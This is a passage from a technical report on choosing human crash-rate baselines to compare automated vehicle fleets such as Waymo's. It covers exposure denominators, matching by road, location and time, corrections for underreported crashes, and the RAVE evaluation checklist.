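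The Federal Highway Administration collects these figures from the states. The road-by-road data leave out local streets and minor rural roads (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Benchmarks*). California estimates traffic on the missing roads from fuel consumption, and Arizona relies partly on past travel patterns and population growth. Both methods can become less accurate, for instance when more people buy electric cars or start working from home.

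Telematics, meaning position data from phones and connected cars, can show hourly traffic on roads without counters. But providers get data from only some vehicles, and that share changes over time, so traffic may seem to rise only because more devices are reporting. Two phones in one car can also be counted as two trips. Telematics is therefore safer for dividing a known total between hours or places than for estimating the total. A fleet with its own instruments avoids these problems because it records every mile it drives, but it covers few drivers. One study of this kind, on ride-hailing in San Francisco, covered 5.6 million miles.

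Automated fleets have the same advantage. Waymo calibrates its distances against odometer readings from the rear wheels, so nearly all the uncertainty about exposure is in the estimates of human driving, and nobody seems to know how large it is. Chen and colleagues put San Francisco County's 2022 rate at 5.86 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets, with a 90 percent interval of 5.68 to 6.03. They calculated the interval by resampling the crashes, which treats the mileage as exact. If people drove 10 percent more than estimated, the rate would be 5.33, well below the interval.

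An error of that size is plausible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took human mileage from federal tables for urbanised areas. Some of those mileage figures, including the ones for Phoenix and San Francisco, changed dramatically in 2024, possibly because of a data error or a change in state reporting. Between 2023 and 2024, the human crash rate rose by 22 percent in Phoenix and fell by 25 percent in San Francisco. Drivers rarely change that much in a year. Teoh and colleagues used the figures anyway after checking that they did not materially affect the conclusions.

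Their San Francisco rate for 2022 is 2.55 per million miles, less than half the figure from Chen and colleagues. Both rates cover police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads, but one is for the urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and the other is for the county, which is only the city. An auditor looking for "the San Francisco crash rate" could pick either.

### Miles, hours and trips

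Miles are not the only possible denominator. The following invented example compares two drivers, one who uses only city streets and one who uses only freeways:

| | City driver | Freeway driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20 mph | 60 mph |
| Length of a trip | 4 miles | 20 miles |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Injury crashes per million hours | 44 | 60 |
| Injury crashes per million trips | 8.8 | 20 |

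The freeway driver is safer per mile but more dangerous per hour and per trip. All three rankings are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone choosing between two routes of the same length should compare rates per mile, since the freeway has less than half the risk over that distance. An employer who pays drivers by the hour and wants to predict next year's crashes would use the rate per hour.

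Crash rates per trip matter for robotaxis because robotaxis also drive without passengers. Suppose a person drives 5 miles to work and crashes 4 times per million miles, or 20 times per million trips. A robotaxi crashes 3 times per million miles but drives 7.5 miles per passenger trip, including the drive to the pickup, so it crashes 22.5 times per million trips. It has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than the person but more per passenger trip. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that someone might have reported to the police, and the car was empty in 31 of them. They warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit of a lower crash rate. Neither Waymo nor any source on human driving publishes mileage by whether a passenger is aboard.

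In practice, researchers measure driving in miles. In their 2026 paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues refer to nearly 20 studies from the past decade that set human benchmarks for automated driving, all per mile.

### Matching the vehicles and the roads

An automated fleet may consist only of cars, avoid freeways and work mainly in busy districts at night. A fair human baseline has to come from similar driving, and each adjustment has to apply to both the crashes and the miles. An analyst who drops truck crashes but keeps truck miles will make car drivers look safer than they are.

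In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) matched crashes to mileage by vehicle and road type in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the area from San Francisco to San Jose. They used police crash records and state mileage estimates for 2023. They kept only passenger vehicles under 10,000 pounds and left out parked ones. Where the police did not know the vehicle type, for instance because the driver had fled, they filled it in from the mix of known types in the area. The mileage data do not separate cars from trucks, so they applied federal estimates of the passenger-vehicle share. In national data, including all vehicle types lowers the crash rate by only about 5 percent.

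Next, they sorted the crashes into freeways and surface streets, meaning all other roads. Most freeways have recognisable names, such as I-280. US Route 101 is a freeway in some places and an ordinary street in others, so for such roads they checked whether the crash happened within 400 metres of a known freeway section.

The miles must also be split between freeways and surface streets. Arizona, Georgia and Texas publish county mileage by road class, but California publishes only the total. For California, the researchers took freeway mileage from the federal data and assigned the rest of the total to surface streets. Overestimating freeway mileage therefore makes freeways look safer than they are and surface streets look more dangerous, and underestimating it does the reverse. Scanlon and colleagues say they did not study the errors in the state estimates.

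Road type turned out to matter much more than vehicle type. Per mile, vehicles were 1.7 to 2.8 times as likely to be in an injury crash on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area. For fatal crashes the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 5.3. Rates on freeways also varied by area:

| Vehicles involved in freeway crashes | Phoenix | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, per million miles | 0.7 | 2.4 |
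| Any airbag deployed, per million miles | 0.355 | 1.033 |
| Fatal, per billion miles | 5 | 14 |

Differences in how police grade injuries can't explain the almost threefold gap in the airbag row, because a deployed airbag means the same thing in every state.

A human crash rate from the wrong roads or the wrong city can make a dangerous system look safe. In the invented example, with rates of 2.2 and 1.0, people have a combined rate of 1.6 if they drive half their miles on each kind of road. A policy that drives only on freeways and has 1.3 injury crashes per million miles is 19 percent below that combined rate, but 30 percent above the human freeway rate of 1.0. Scanlon and colleagues note that a system in Phoenix could similarly match Atlanta's rate of fatal freeway crashes and still have nearly three times the rate of human drivers in Phoenix.

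Low freeway crash rates also make improvements slow to prove. A system that reduced fatal freeway crashes by 25 percent would need to drive between 8.4 and 21.4 billion miles, depending on the area, to have a good chance of showing the reduction statistically.

### Matching the place

Crash rates also vary within a county. Chen and colleagues, who work for Waymo, therefore divide each county into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each one by the fleet's mileage there:

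matched rate = Σ (fleet miles in area s × human crash rate in area s) / Σ (fleet miles in area s)

They call the result a dynamic benchmark because it changes as the fleet's driving changes. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles in the suburbs, where they drive 80 percent of their miles, and 10 times per million in the centre, where they drive the rest. The county average is 5.2. The matched rate is 4.6 for a fleet that drives 10 percent of its miles in the centre and 7.6 for one that drives 60 percent there, even though the human drivers are the same in both cases.

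The researchers used 2022 crash records and 21.9 million driverless Waymo miles, up to June 2024, from the counties that contain San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each area was a grid cell of about 1.27 square kilometres. They estimated relative human mileage in each cell from traffic counts and road lengths, then scaled it to match the county's total for passenger vehicles on surface streets. The table shows the matched human rate divided by the county average:

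| Crash severity | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show any difference from the county average in San Francisco or Los Angeles. The police-reported figures are much more certain. In San Francisco, the adjustment raises the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles.

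The ratio of the matched human rate to the county average was below 1 during Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, most of which were in the Sunset, a southwestern district with relatively few crashes per mile. It rose to over 1.3 after Waymo launched its commercial service and moved into the denser northeast. In the Phoenix area, the ratio was 1.01 for an early fleet that stayed in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for its successor, which also served the centre.

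Without this adjustment, a policy can seem to get worse when only the area where it drives has changed. For example, suppose a policy always crashes 20 percent less often than people do in the same places. Its crash rate would be 28 percent below the county average in an area where the human rate is 0.9 times that average, but 10 percent above it where the ratio is 1.38.

The method's road-by-road traffic data leave out local streets, but its crash counts include them, so a residential cell may look more dangerous than it is. Police also record some crash locations imprecisely, which is one reason the cells are fairly large. Within a cell, a fleet might drive only on the busy main road, while the human rate also covers quiet side streets. Chen and colleagues note that large areas tend to pull the matched rate towards the county average.

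### Matching the hour and the day

Traffic counts give a daily average for each road, so matching by time of day requires another source. For San Francisco, Chen and colleagues used a county estimate of human mileage by time of day in 2016 and that year's crashes to calculate relative crash rates, where 1 is the average over the whole day.

| Time | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative rate of police-reported crashes |
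|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Multiplying Waymo's shares by the relative rates and adding the results gives about 1.08, which differs from the published 1.07 because of rounding. The adjustment for time is therefore much smaller than the 1.38 for place. But the last time window is eight and a half hours long and combines the early evening with the hours after midnight, which may hide much of the effect. The data also cover all road types and vehicles. The researchers adjusted for place and time separately, and multiplying 1.38 by 1.07 would give a combined figure only if the two effects were independent. They may not be, since a fleet that drives late probably drives near bars and restaurants.

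A later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, accounts for both where and when people drive. It combines 2023 crash and mileage data from the four counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with detailed traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company. Human crash rates on surface streets peaked between midnight and 4 am, at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends. If people had driven in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars over 127 million miles, their crash rate would have been 1.41 to 1.71 times as high, depending on crash severity.

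The hours after midnight explain only part of that increase. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive just 1.5 percent of their miles overnight, while Waymo drives four times that share, or about 6 percent. If the crash rate in those hours is four times the average, the larger share raises the matched rate by about 14 percent. The rest must come from differences in where the miles are driven and in how they are spread over other times.

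Waymo also reports fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, the rate in Memphis was 8.4 times the rate in Boston. A national average would overstate Boston's rate by a factor of about three and understate Memphis's by about the same factor.

Driving at 2 am is dangerous partly because it is dark and partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. An automated car also has to cope with the dark but can't be drunk, so a human crash rate matched by hour is too lenient a standard for comparing it with a sober, alert driver. The rate is still suitable for comparing the car with the people it replaces at that hour. Matching by road type mostly avoids this problem.

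Waymo also benefits from most of these adjustments, which raise the human rate and make its own cars look better. Other researchers therefore need to be able to repeat the calculation. Waymo's interest doesn't make the adjustments wrong, though. The same method lowered the human rate for Waymo's early driving in San Francisco, and it would make a fleet that avoids dangerous areas look worse.

### What operators would have to publish

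For most operators, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, because the federal crash reports include neither miles nor hours. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2026) argue that operators should publish their mileage whether or not the government requires it. They also want operators to report where and when the fleet drove, the type of each crash, and its severity on a scale that matches police records.

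Operators could publish total miles for each grid cell. The paper doesn't propose releasing the route of every trip, which could reveal where passengers went. It recommends publishing human benchmarks before a fleet has driven much, and fixing the reporting period before the analysis. Otherwise, a company could try several comparisons and report the one it likes best.

As of December 2025, Waymo was the only company Scanlon and colleagues knew of that shared such data. Waymo (2025) added a file showing how its miles are distributed within each area, so that others could reproduce its adjustment for place. Reproducing the adjustment for time would also require miles by hour and day. The proposal would require little more from Waymo, which already publishes much of this, and would put pressure on its competitors.

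Teoh and colleagues, who work outside Waymo, have asked for much the same. They could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies release little or no mileage data. They want mandatory, standardised mileage reports by month and location, with driverless miles kept separate from miles under human supervision. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but they can't calculate crash rates.

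An operator that publishes its mileage still has a conflict of interest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator usually has the best exposure data and also a stake in the result. They recommend transparent methods and independent replication where feasible. Replication alone would not catch a wrong mileage total, because everyone would start from the same mileage data. A regulator could check the total against odometer readings from a sample of cars.

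### How the denominator can decide an audit

Suppose a policy has 7 police-reportable crashes per million miles in San Francisco, and an auditor passes it if it crashes less often than people do. The result depends on the human rate the auditor picks:

| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urbanised area, 2022 | 2.55 | Fails, at 2.7 times the human rate |
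| San Francisco County, 2022 | 5.86 | Fails, 19% worse |
| County, matched to Waymo's driving | 8.08 | Passes, 13% better |

The third row is the fairest comparison if the policy drove where Waymo drives. If it drove mainly in the Sunset, even the county average would be too lenient.

The choice of human crash rate can also change whether a reward function passes an audit. Suppose the auditor requires that a reward function stop favouring driving over parking once the crash rate reaches ten times the human rate. A function with an indifference point of 15,000 miles per crash favours driving up to about 67 crashes per million miles. It fails against the county average, which sets the limit at 58.6, but passes against the matched rate, which sets it at 80.8.

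Crash rates per hour and per mile can also lead to different conclusions, because many reward functions give points for time spent at the desired speed. For example, a function might give 1 point per second at that speed, 0 for staying parked and −36 million for a crash. Its indifference point is one crash per 10,000 hours at any speed, which is one per 200,000 miles at 20 mph and one per 600,000 miles at 60 mph. An auditor who requires at least 300,000 miles per crash would reject the same function for city streets and accept it for freeways.

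The published reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested are too lenient by far more than 38 percent, so none of these corrections would make them acceptable. The choice of denominator changes the conclusion only when a system is already close to human performance, as the policy in the table is.

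## Which crashes are counted and which drivers are compared

Even when mileage is known exactly, a crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. Operators of automated driving systems in the US have to report minor bumps that most people would never report, while human crash records mostly contain police-reported crashes. Comparing the two directly makes automated cars look worse than they are. The human average also includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars, which makes automated cars look better than they would if compared with sober adults in new cars.

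### What each side has to report

From 2021, operators had to report to NHTSA any physical contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any injury, death or property damage, even a scratched mirror. The rule also covers crashes that the automated car may have contributed to without touching anything, for instance by braking.

The agency narrowed the rule in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), operators must still report every crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must report lesser damage only if it is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car crashed alone, or the automated car hit the other vehicle or object. For example, an operator must report $500 of damage if its robotaxi rolls into a parked car, but not if another car rolls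 into its waiting robotaxi.

A fleet's reported crash rate could therefore have dropped in mid-2025, and the share of its reported crashes in which its vehicle hit something rather than being hit could have risen, without any change in its driving. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and has declined to add mileage to them.

For human drivers, the threshold for reporting a crash depends on the state. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives it as $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, while Pennsylvania counts only crashes after which a vehicle needs a tow. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that many drivers don't report crashes above the threshold, partly to avoid a higher insurance premium.

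Some crashes that police record are missing from state data. California does not require police agencies to submit reports of crashes without injuries, and some agencies submit only some of them or none. In San Francisco's 2022 data for surface streets, 68 percent of the vehicles in police-reported crashes were in a crash that injured someone, compared with 29 percent nationally. A gap this wide suggests that many minor crashes are missing, although a dense city with many pedestrians may well have a higher share of injury crashes.

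### How underreporting moves a baseline

Scanlon and colleagues collect the main US estimates of how much is missing from police records:

| Event | Share not reported to police |
|---|---|
| Crash with property damage only, from surveys and insurance records | 60% |
| Crash with property damage only, from cameras in volunteers' cars | 84% |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 32% |
| Person with a moderate injury | 27% |
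| Person with a serious injury | 6% |
| Fatal crash | Assumed to be 0% |

The 84 percent comes from a 2016 study by Blanco and colleagues, and the other estimates come from a 2023 NHTSA report that relies on data more than a decade old. Local figures can be much worse. When San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police reports, it found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28 percent of severely injured pedestrians.

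To correct a rate, one divides it by the share of crashes that people do report:

corrected rate = reported rate / (1 − share unreported)

The table applies this to passenger vehicles on US surface streets in 2022, in crashed vehicles per million miles.

| | Police-reported | Corrected, 60% of damage-only crashes missing | Corrected, 84% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 2.89 | 7.17 | 18.06 |
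| Injury or death | 1.21 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| All | 4.10 | 8.94 | 19.8 |

Suppose an automated fleet reports 10 contacts of any kind per million miles. That is 2.4 times the human crash rate in police records, 12 percent above the human rate after the smaller correction for unreported crashes, and half the human rate after the larger one. The result depends almost entirely on the share of minor crashes that go unreported, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Neither estimate of that share is clearly better. The surveys relied on people to remember and admit their crashes, and didn't define the smallest crash that counts. The camera study observed the crashes, but its researchers judged the damage from video and relied on the drivers to say whether they had called the police.

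Correcting for crashes that police never recorded also can't restore those they recorded but the state database lacks. In San Francisco, the correction raises the rate from 5.86 to 10.5 or 17.6, but the original count probably lacks many damage-only crashes that police recorded. If the city had the national ratio of damage-only to injury crashes, even the smaller correction would give a rate of about 29. That is probably too high for such a dense city, but it shows how much the corrected rate depends on which crashes the state database includes.

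These figures also help explain the San Francisco ride-hailing rate of one crash per 24,800 km, or 64.9 per million miles, which is 11 times the police-reported rate. Researchers identified the ride-hailing crashes from sensors and insurance claims, and Scanlon and colleagues could not determine the smallest impact they counted. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that ride-hailing drivers are worse than other San Francisco drivers.

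A corrected rate is often the better reference for checking a reward function, because a simulator usually penalises every contact. The corrected national rates are one crash every 180,000 km and one every 81,000 km. Both are more lenient than the police-reported rate, but the nine published reward functions are far more lenient than either.

### Trimming the automated count instead

Researchers can also remove minor crashes from the automated vehicles' records without adjusting the human records. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the crashes.

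The comparison is still not quite even. People often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, so the human count remains too low and the automated cars look worse than they should. But the operators write the descriptions and may leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a November 2026 study by Doyeon Jang, had a language model apply a similar standard to the descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the same reports. The model marked 7.5 percent of injury crashes and 18 percent of airbag crashes as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury or the airbag. Such errors make the automated cars look better.

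A physical cut-off avoids the judgment about reasonable people, but the crash rate can depend heavily on which cut-off is chosen. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Waymo's driverless cars in which 48 percent of the reported crashes had an estimated change in speed of less than 1 mph, so excluding them cuts the crash rate almost in half.

The most reliable option is to count only outcomes that are recorded the same way for human drivers and driving systems, such as a deployed airbag, a serious injury or a death, but these are rare. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that a system with half the human crash rate would need to drive about 1.3 million miles to show the difference for crashes of any severity, 240 million for serious injuries and 1.45 billion for deaths.

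### The early comparisons

Several early studies compared crashes of automated test cars in California, each with a human ready to take over, to police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) lists their results. The table gives five of them in crashes per million miles, from Schoettle and Sivak, Dixit and colleagues, Favarò and colleagues, Blanco and colleagues, and Teoh and Kidd.

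| Study | Automated cars | Human drivers | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak, 2015 | 9.1 | 4.1 | All contacts against estimated police-reportable crashes |
| Dixit and colleagues, 2016 | 21.2 | 0.5 | All contacts against highway patrol records |
| Favarò and colleagues, 2017 | 23.8 | 2.0 | All contacts against police-reported crashes |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2016 | 3.2 | 4.2 | Police-reportable crashes on both sides |
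| Teoh and Kidd, 2017 | 2.2 | 6.1 | Police-reportable against police-reported crashes |

In the first three rows, the automated cars seem to crash between 2 and 42 times as often as people. In the last two, where the researchers left out minor contacts, they crash less often. The comparison by Dixit and colleagues has another problem, because the highway patrol covers mainly state and federal roads, while much of the testing took place on local streets.

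The last two rows also have weaknesses. Blanco and colleagues had only four police-reportable crashes, so their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 11.4. Teoh and Kidd included the mileage of all vehicle types but only the crashes of passenger vehicles, which lowers the human rate. They also left out freeway mileage but kept freeway crashes, which raises it.

Scanlon and colleagues also found an arithmetic error in five studies, including those by Schoettle and Sivak, Favarò and colleagues, and Blanco and colleagues. These studies compared a human rate that counted crashes with a fleet rate that counted the fleet's vehicles involved in crashes. Because crashes nationally involve an average of 1.78 vehicles, this makes the human rate 44 percent too low.

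### Whose driving sets the human rate

Human crash rates cover only the trips people chose to make. Someone who stays at home in a snowstorm adds neither miles nor crashes, and those who do drive are probably more likely to have winter tyres and experience of snow. So the recorded crash rate in snow is lower than it would be if everyone drove, which makes it a strict standard for a robotaxi in the same snow.

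The bias reverses if a fleet stops for snow and a researcher compares it with the human average for all weather. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles on clear roads and 12 times in snow, and drive 3 percent of their miles in snow. Their average is 4.24, so a fleet that drives only on clear roads, as safely as people do there, has a crash rate 6 percent below the human average. None of the earlier police-report studies that Scanlon and colleagues reviewed adjusted for weather, mainly because mileage records don't include it. Crash records also leave a gap for checking reward functions, because they contain no cancelled trips, the closest human equivalent of the parked car in the indifference test.

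Drunk and very young drivers raise the average human crash rate, which makes an automated system look safer by comparison. If people drove 1 percent of all miles drunk, at 37 times the sober risk, those miles would produce 27 percent of all crashes, and the sober rate would be 26 percent below the average. A system that crashed 20 percent less often than the average driver would then crash 9 percent more often than a sober one. In a separate paper, Goodall proposed a "model driver" baseline, which uses risk estimates from monitored driving to adjust the overall crash rate to that of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver.

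Vehicle age biases the comparison in the same direction. Robotaxis are mostly recent models, while the human fleet includes many cars without automatic emergency braking. The checklist paper cites a 2017 study in which forward collision warning and automatic braking together halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front. An automated system that halves this rate relative to older cars may therefore do no better than a person driving a new car. Newer cars also protect their occupants better, which lowers the injury rate regardless of driving skill. The insurer Swiss Re accounted for vehicle age by comparing Waymo's liability claims with those of newer human-driven vehicles as well as those of the whole human fleet.

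It is less clear whether professional drivers are a stricter baseline than ordinary motorists. They have more practice, so they presumably crash less often in the same traffic. But ride-hailing drivers spend their days in busy districts and stop at the kerb to pick people up, which should raise their crash rate. Robotaxis do the same kind of driving, so ride-hailing drivers are a closer match for them, provided that researchers count the same kinds of crashes for both.

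Volunteers in monitored driving studies differ from the population in ways that researchers can only partly correct. The largest US study, SHRP 2, put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 people, mostly between 2012 and 2014. It recruited many of the youngest and oldest drivers, who crash more. People aged 16 to 24 made up 37 percent of the participants but 12 percent of licensed drivers, so Blanco and colleagues gave their driving a weight of 12/37, or 0.32. Weighting every age group this way lowered the rate for all crashes from 26.8 to 20.2 per million miles. The unweighted rate would have made automated cars look considerably better. Weighting by age can't correct for two other possible differences: careful people may be more willing to volunteer, and people may drive more carefully when a camera is recording them. Both would lower the human rate and make automated cars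 look worse.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Most operators don't publish their mileage, so Jang compared the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers had, which doesn't require mileage. The data on automated vehicles came from reports that operators file with NHTSA. After removing duplicates and cases that did not qualify, Jang had 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Of these, 828 were from 2021 to 2024, the years for which the national sample of police-reported human crashes was available. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, classified each incident from its description, using the crash types in the federal data.

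Because the reporting rules differ, Jang ran the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash. Some require a minimum severity, such as a deployed airbag or at least a suspected minor injury, and others use the reasonable-person standard. Two differences appeared under every definition. The figures below divide each crash type's share of driverless crashes by its share of human crashes.

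| Crash type | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 |

A low ratio of crash shares does not necessarily mean a low crash rate. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles and an automated fleet crashes 10 times, and each total includes one single-vehicle crash. Single-vehicle crashes then make up 25 percent of the human total and 10 percent of the fleet's, a ratio of 0.4, even though both have them at the same rate.

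The single-vehicle result is more reliable than the turning result. The language model assigned the correct crash type only 74 percent of the time, but it found every single-vehicle crash that Jang could check and wrongly added some others, so correcting its errors lowers the ratio. Jang could not check the turning crashes directly, but set a rough upper limit by counting every collision between motor vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. With that count, the ratio stayed below 1 in the main comparisons but rose to 1.24 when Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

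Operators also describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters no driver on the form, while Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, entered a remote driver. Selecting only reports with no driver gives 456 incidents, all but one from Waymo. The ratios above use a broader definition that covers 576 incidents, but both differences remain under the narrower one.

Towing was a poor measure of severity. In the full set of incidents, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because the automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it. Fleets also tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, for example because a sensor is broken. If any crash with a tow counts as severe, reversing crashes seem to make up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted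 only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

Empty cars distort injury figures in a similar way. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes in this part of the study, compared with 66 percent of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars had no passengers. Among those with passengers the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Comparing only occupied cars introduces another selection effect, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times from trips to the next pickup. Whether to exclude empty cars also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If nobody is hurt in a crash because the car was empty, the reduction in harm is real, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

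### Using the struck cars as a measure of exposure

Jang also estimated how readily automated cars run into the vehicle ahead, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method treats the cars that others hit as a rough sample of the traffic. If a group of cars makes up 10 percent of the traffic, it should also make up about 10 percent of the cars that get rear-ended. One can then compare how often the group does the hitting:

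striking ratio = times the group hits another vehicle from behind / times another vehicle hits it from behind

For all human drivers together, the ratio of striking to struck cars in rear-end crashes is 1, because each two-car crash has one of each. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

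These figures come from the form's point-of-contact field, not from the language model's classifications of the descriptions. Those classifications tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them.

The method assumes that other drivers hit automated cars as often per mile as they hit anyone else. Scanlon and colleagues call it "likely ill-suited" to automated driving for this reason in their 2026 paper on scientific consensus. The software controls all of the braking and stopping, so it may change how often other cars run into the automated car. A car that gets hit more because it stops abruptly or in unexpected places will have a lower striking ratio, even if it hits other cars just as often.

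In Goodall's study of automated test cars in California up to early 2020, other vehicles hit the cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human drivers in SHRP 2. Part of the gap comes from where the cars drove, since the human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial districts. The difference was largest when the struck car was standing still, at 8.9 for automated cars and 1.8 for human drivers in those districts. Goodall concludes that if the cars' behaviour contributed, where and when they stopped is a more likely cause than how hard they braked.

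If automated cars ran into others as often as people do, but got hit 4.8 times as often, their striking ratio would be 0.21. This falls within Jang's interval, so a bias of this size could produce a result like Jang's without any improvement in driving. Jang replies that driverless cars in the rear-end crashes were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52 percent against 65 percent), so there is no sign of this problem in the data.

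The mileage-based results for Waymo are stronger evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, and that others rear-ended them 40 percent less often. Dividing Waymo's relative rate of striking others (0.09) by its relative rate of being struck (0.60) gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. This ratio measures the reduction in striking others only if Waymo's cars and human drivers are struck equally often per mile. That assumption fails here too, but in the other direction. Because Waymo's cars were struck less often, the ratio implies an 85 percent reduction when the actual one was 91 percent. If an operator doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can't tell whether the ratio overstates or understates the reduction.

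### What the RAVE checklist guards against

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and companies met in Washington to agree on how to evaluate automated fleets that are already on the road. Some of them then wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which has fifteen recommendations. Grouped by the errors they prevent, they come to this:

| Error | What the checklist asks for |
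|---|---|
| Comparing every contact with police-reported crashes, or vehicles with crashes | Match the reporting rules, driving conditions and units on both sides |
| Making a system look safer through a convenient assumption | Try other assumptions, or choose one that understates its safety |
| Reading a tow as a sign of heavy damage | Prefer outcomes that can be measured directly, and discuss their biases |
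| Treating a corrected crash rate as if it were a count | Document the correction and the uncertainty it adds |
| Mistaking chance for a real difference | Report confidence intervals or statistical tests |
| Publishing a result that nobody can repeat or place in context | Describe the data, the fleet, each step of the analysis and its limits |
| Asking only whether a system is "safer", or reporting only favourable subsets | State a specific question, build on past work and justify what was left out |
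| Drawing conclusions about driverless cars from supervised ones, or about deaths from minor crashes | Keep the conclusions within what the study measured |
| Misjudging differences in miles per crash | Report crashes per mile |

Equal increases in miles per crash can prevent different shares of crashes, which is easy to overlook. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash prevents half of all crashes, while going from 750,000 to 1 million prevents a quarter, although both increases are 250,000 miles. Readers can make the same mistake with an indifference point given in kilometres per collision.

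The checklist covers what researchers should consider but usually not which method they should choose. A researcher could follow it using either the 60 or the 84 percent estimate of underreporting, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about the fleet with 10 contacts per million miles, though a careful researcher would report both. The checklist also requires matching the reporting rules and the units but only recommends matching the driving conditions. That may be realistic, because the necessary data often don't exist. But matching by place alone raised the human crash rate used as the benchmark for Waymo's San Francisco driving by 38 percent, so a study that doesn't match driving conditions can meet every requirement and still get the comparison wrong.

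## Comparing deployed driving systems with human crash rates

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough driverless mileage to allow a comparison with human crash rates. Its researchers regularly update one such comparison. Teoh and colleagues published an outside one in July 2026, with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Both find that Waymo's cars crash far less per mile than human drivers, although the human injury rates they use for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. A low crash rate is also weaker evidence about a system's objective than one might expect.

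### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that operators filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, each reported every Cruise crash. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event was not a real crash, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car. They dropped two more that lacked a usable description.

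They then applied the reasonable-person standard to the other 736, ignoring the cost of the sensors. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 maybe reportable, and counted both.

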